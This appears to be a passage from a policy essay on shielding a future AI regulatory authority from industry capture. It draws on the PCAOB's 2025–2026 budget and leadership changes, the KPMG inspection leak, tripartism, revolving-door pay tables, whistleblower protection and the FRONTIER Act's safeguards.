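The leak came to light in 2017 because a KPMG partner heard about the latest list and reported it. The firm told the authorities and dismissed those involved. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over the leak and its auditors' cheating on training exams, a modest sum for a firm that earns billions of dollars a year.

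An AI authority would have similar secrets. If it planned to repeat a tenth of an auditor's tests, for example, the auditor would want to know which tenth. The authority could choose the sample at the last moment, tell only the people who need it, and record who opens the file. These precautions are easy, but the job offers that made the KPMG leak possible are harder to deal with, because the inspectors an audit firm most wants to hire are the ones who know most about inspections.

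### The fight over the board in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't need a yearly appropriation from Congress. The accounting firms it inspects don't pay the levy, and no single payer can cut off the board's funding by leaving. But the SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its budget, and both powers have mattered a great deal recently.

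In June 2025 the Senate's parliamentarian struck out a provision in President Trump's budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget for the board of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. It cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, according to the SEC (2026). The White House budget office also withheld $20.6 million by applying automatic federal spending cuts to the board, even though the money came from the levy rather than from taxpayers, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026).

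A week later the SEC appointed a new chairman and three new members to the PCAOB. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had worked for the accounting firm EY for forty years until 2019 (SEC, 2026). In the spring he asked for comments on which parts of a new quality-control standard might be unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In June the board proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

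This looks like what the big accounting firms would want, but it isn't enough to show capture. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has openly favoured lighter regulation and serves under an elected president. He argues that the SEC's control of the budget is a crucial check on the board's power over audit firms. No public evidence shows that the firms caused the changes. The board is also still active. It divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units in November (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*) and approved a plan that includes overhauling inspections to find faults faster (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC approves the $350 million budget, the board will have about an eighth less to spend in 2027 than it had in 2025.

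A levy would protect an AI authority only from the people who would otherwise have funded it. Whoever appoints its leaders and approves its spending could still weaken it, whether or not a company asked them to.

### Giving a public-interest group a seat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different kind of protection in *Tripartism* (1991). In their view, regulators and companies often do best by cooperating. A company that reports a fault and fixes it quickly shouldn't face the same penalty as one that hides it. But cooperation requires trust, discretion and repeated meetings, which also make capture easier.

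One proposal for preventing capture is to give a public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental charity, all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with a company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. The regulator could still be lenient with a cooperative company, but the group would know and could object.

Doing a company favours is riskier for officials when a competent group outside the authority reads the same files. Officials face much the same calculation as a lenient auditor. For example, an official might expect a lenient decision to bring a future job worth $300,000, but stand to lose $1 million if the favour were exposed. If hardly anyone else sees the file, the chance of exposure might be 5%, so the expected cost of leniency is $50,000, well below the value of the job. If a competent group also reads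 the file and has a 50% chance of noticing and exposing the favour, the expected cost rises to $500,000. The official would be better off honest whenever the chance of exposure is above 30%. A group with the right to sue can also enforce the rule itself, which makes a favour from the official worth less to the company.

The developer could also capture the group, with a donation, a research grant or jobs for its staff. Ayres and Braithwaite would let groups compete for the seat, so that a captured group could lose it to a rival. That helps if outsiders can tell that the group has been captured, but they often couldn't, because much of its work would be confidential. A fixed term and a ban on money from developers would make capture harder, although many AI safety organisations already have some connection to the companies through funding, friends or former colleagues.

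A group can also be too zealous. If a developer reports a near miss and the authority lets it fix the problem without a fine, but the group sues anyway, other developers will learn not to report theirs. Competition for the seat might make this worse, because donors may prefer the group that sounds toughest. One compromise is to let the group sue only if the authority has refused to act or has given no adequate reason for its decision.

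Choosing a group would be especially difficult in AI, where people disagree about what the public interest is. Giving seats to both a charity that worries about catastrophes and one that defends open-source developers would be fairer, but would expose secrets to more people. A few representatives with security clearance could read the most dangerous material and publicly disagree with a decision without publishing the details.

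The PCAOB has a much weaker version of this. Its Investor Advisory Group, which was seeking new members in October (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Seeks Nominations for Two Advisory Groups*), advises the board but takes no part in its dealings with individual firms. Such a group can complain about a general policy but can't see a favour to one company.

### Money and political control

A levy needs careful design when few companies pay it. Before the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking regulator, got its funding from fees on the institutions it supervised, some of which could choose a different regulator. Washington Mutual, a large lender that failed in 2008, supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. An AI authority could depend even more on individual companies, because two or three developers might pay most of the levy. The law should therefore make the levy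 compulsory, set the authority's income several years in advance, and prevent developers from paying less by moving to a more lenient regulator.

More secure funding leaves voters less able to correct an authority that makes bad decisions. An authority might delay useful medical research for years because its staff are overcautious, and an elected government should be able to change that. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that PCAOB members' legal protection from dismissal left the president with too little control over them. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss them without showing misconduct.

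The best compromise is probably to let elected politicians change the rules but not individual decisions. They could vote to relax a testing requirement for every developer, but they couldn't ask an official for a favourable report on one company or cut the authority's budget during an investigation. An industry could still capture the legislature, but it would need a public vote to change the rules.

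### Pay and moves to industry

An authority also needs to pay experts enough to keep them. Wei and colleagues recommend better salaries, working conditions and training for regulators, along with ethics officers who understand AI. The PCAOB used to pay its chair $672,676 a year, partly to attract people from accounting firms. It has been able to attract and keep experts, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. The chair's salary has since been cut to about $323,000. Atkins says lower pay fits the ethos of public service, and a salary far above a cabinet secretary's is hard to defend to taxpayers. But an AI authority has to compete for experts with some of the richest employers in the world.

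Paying officials more and limiting their moves to industry both make a future industry job less tempting. The table describes an imaginary official who looks five years ahead and could earn $1 million a year at a developer. In this example, a lenient decision raises the official's chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points.

| Arrangement | Extra pay from the job over five years | Average gain from leniency |
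|---|---|---|
| Government salary of $200,000, no waiting period | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Government salary of $500,000, no waiting period | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| Government salary of $200,000, two-year wait | $2.4 million | $240,000 |
| Government salary of $500,000, two-year wait | $1.5 million | $150,000 |

Neither measure removes the temptation. Some good people would also refuse to join the authority if a waiting period kept them from returning to their field for two years, a drawback that the table omits.

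Research on officials who later take private jobs is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. The prospect of a private job may therefore corrupt officials whose work is mostly hidden but encourage those who can impress employers by winning cases. Much of an AI authority's work would be confidential, which makes it more like patent examination in this respect.

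Strict rules about past employment would exclude many candidates. If 300 people could lead an inspection of a frontier developer and 200 of them had worked for one in the past five years, a five-year ban would leave 100 people to staff the authority, the private auditors and the universities. It would be better to make new officials sell their shares and keep them away from cases involving their former employers. A ban on officials taking a job with a company they recently supervised limits recruitment less, because it applies only when they leave.

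### Published contacts and written reasons

Officials could publish whom they met, when, what they discussed and which documents they received. These records would show if an authority met OpenAI twenty times and its critics once, without revealing how to get past a bioweapon filter. They would have been useful for the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models, because outsiders don't know what the companies asked for.

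Requiring managers to give written reasons when they overrule their specialists is probably more valuable. When managers at the Federal Aviation Administration overruled their specialists at Boeing's request, the important question was whether Boeing had the better argument. If a manager has to explain such a decision in writing and attach the specialists' objections, another engineer can judge the arguments later. A manager who can't think of a good explanation may also change the decision.

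A public log of meetings can miss sensitive discussions, which companies and officials may move to private dinners. It also can't reveal influence through group identity, friendship or status. Wei and colleagues list no remedy for these kinds of influence and call for more research. Publishing everything would expose legitimate secrets, including the authority's own test questions. An independent reviewer with clearance should decide what stays secret, because officials could otherwise use secrecy to protect themselves.

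Too much secrecy also helps companies that delay the cases against them. The PCAOB has to keep its investigations confidential until it reaches a settlement or final decision. According to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in March 2026 that accounting firms therefore drag cases out so that the public doesn't learn of them for years. An AI authority could avoid this by publishing formal charges once it has enough evidence to bring them. Some of the companies charged would turn out to be innocent, but people charged with crimes in open court already face the same risk.

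### Whistleblowers and outside reviewers

Employees are often the only people who know that something has gone wrong, as they were at KPMG. An AI authority needs reports from developers' staff who know about a hidden danger and from its own staff who have seen a manager suppress a finding.

Carmen Segarra's case shows how the law can fail to protect a regulator's own staff. She examined the investment bank Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which dismissed her in 2012. She said that her managers had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her. A judge threw out her lawsuit, partly because she had accused Goldman of failing to follow official guidance rather than a law or regulation, so the statute that protects bank examiners didn't cover her complaint.

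Many AI safety rules are voluntary, so whistleblower protection should not be limited to reports of illegal conduct. It should also cover reports that a developer has broken its own framework or that an official has suppressed evidence. It should apply to reports made to a legislative committee or an inspector outside the authority, because employees can't safely complain to their managers about those managers' own conduct. Some whistleblowers will be mistaken, and some may want revenge, but investigators can check their reports. Without protection, other employees may be too afraid to report at all.

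Outside reviewers can look for problems that no single employee sees. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. His report described examiners who were too deferential to banks and afraid to speak up. The New York Fed kept the report confidential, and it became public only after a commission investigating the crisis obtained it. Such a review is much more likely to change an agency if legislators and the public can read it.

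Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Government Accountability Office would report on the independence of the private assessors but not of the government office that licenses them. The Government Accountability Office could cover both with little extra work. For example, it could check how many officials had worked for developers or left to join them, how often managers overruled specialists, and whether companies received different penalties for similar violations.

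### What the federal bill would do for the authority

The FRONTIER Act protects the private assessors' independence better than the authority's own.

| Safeguard | What the bill includes |
|---|---|
| Secure leadership | None: the Secretary of Commerce appoints the head, who has no fixed term |
| Funding outside yearly appropriations | Only fees that cover the cost of registering developers |
| Limits on officials' moves to industry | None beyond general federal ethics rules |
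| Published contacts | None |
| Published reasons | For final emergency orders and for reviews of which developers the law covers |
| Whistleblowers | A confidential channel for reporting incidents, but no protection from dismissal |
| Several enforcers | The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Outside report on independence | For private assessors only |

The reporting channel is open to the public, so a developer's employee could use it. But officials would not have to review reports from anyone but developers, so they could ignore an employee's report, which is more likely to contain something the developer wants to hide.

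State attorneys general are the bill's best protection against a captured federal office. They answer to different voters, and one could sue a developer that federal officials had decided not to sue. However, if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case has to stop until the federal case ends, and it can resume only if that case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore protect the developer from a stricter state. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge approves it.

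Having several enforcers helps only if they are independent of each other. In 2026 the SEC began hiring for a new group to investigate auditors, work that overlaps with the PCAOB's. The National Law Review suggests that the group may be a sign that the SEC is taking over as the main enforcer, in which case accountants would have one serious enforcer rather than two. The two were never fully independent, because the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members.

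### The case for relying on courts instead

Some of these problems would disappear if governments relied less on a specialised authority and more on lawsuits. A judge hears cases from many industries, usually doesn't expect to work for the defendant, and has to listen to both sides in public. Victims and their lawyers earn money by exposing what a company did wrong, so they don't depend on politicians for funding. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which can reveal a regulator's failures as well as the company's.

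Courts work best when harm has happened and somebody can prove who caused it. A catastrophe may do more damage than a developer can pay for. If a developer worth $500 billion did $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. It can be hard to prove that a particular model helped a terrorist, and a court can't compensate people who have died. Judges also rarely have the expertise to decide in advance whether a filter is good enough. Companies can influence this system too, by hiring better lawyers or persuading legislators to limit their liability.

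Courts can check the authority, but they are better at stopping it from doing too much than at making it act. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, American judges usually won't order an agency to enforce a rule. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer sue to challenge an emergency order against its model, but it would give nobody a specific right to challenge a refusal to issue one. An official who feared being sued would therefore have more reason to be lenient than strict.

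Liability is still worth keeping alongside an authority because the two are likely to fail for different reasons. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may overlook a fault that a victim's lawyer would have a strong incentive to find. Legislators lose this advantage if they protect a developer from lawsuits whenever the authority has approved its model, because a captured authority could then take away victims' right to sue by approving the model.
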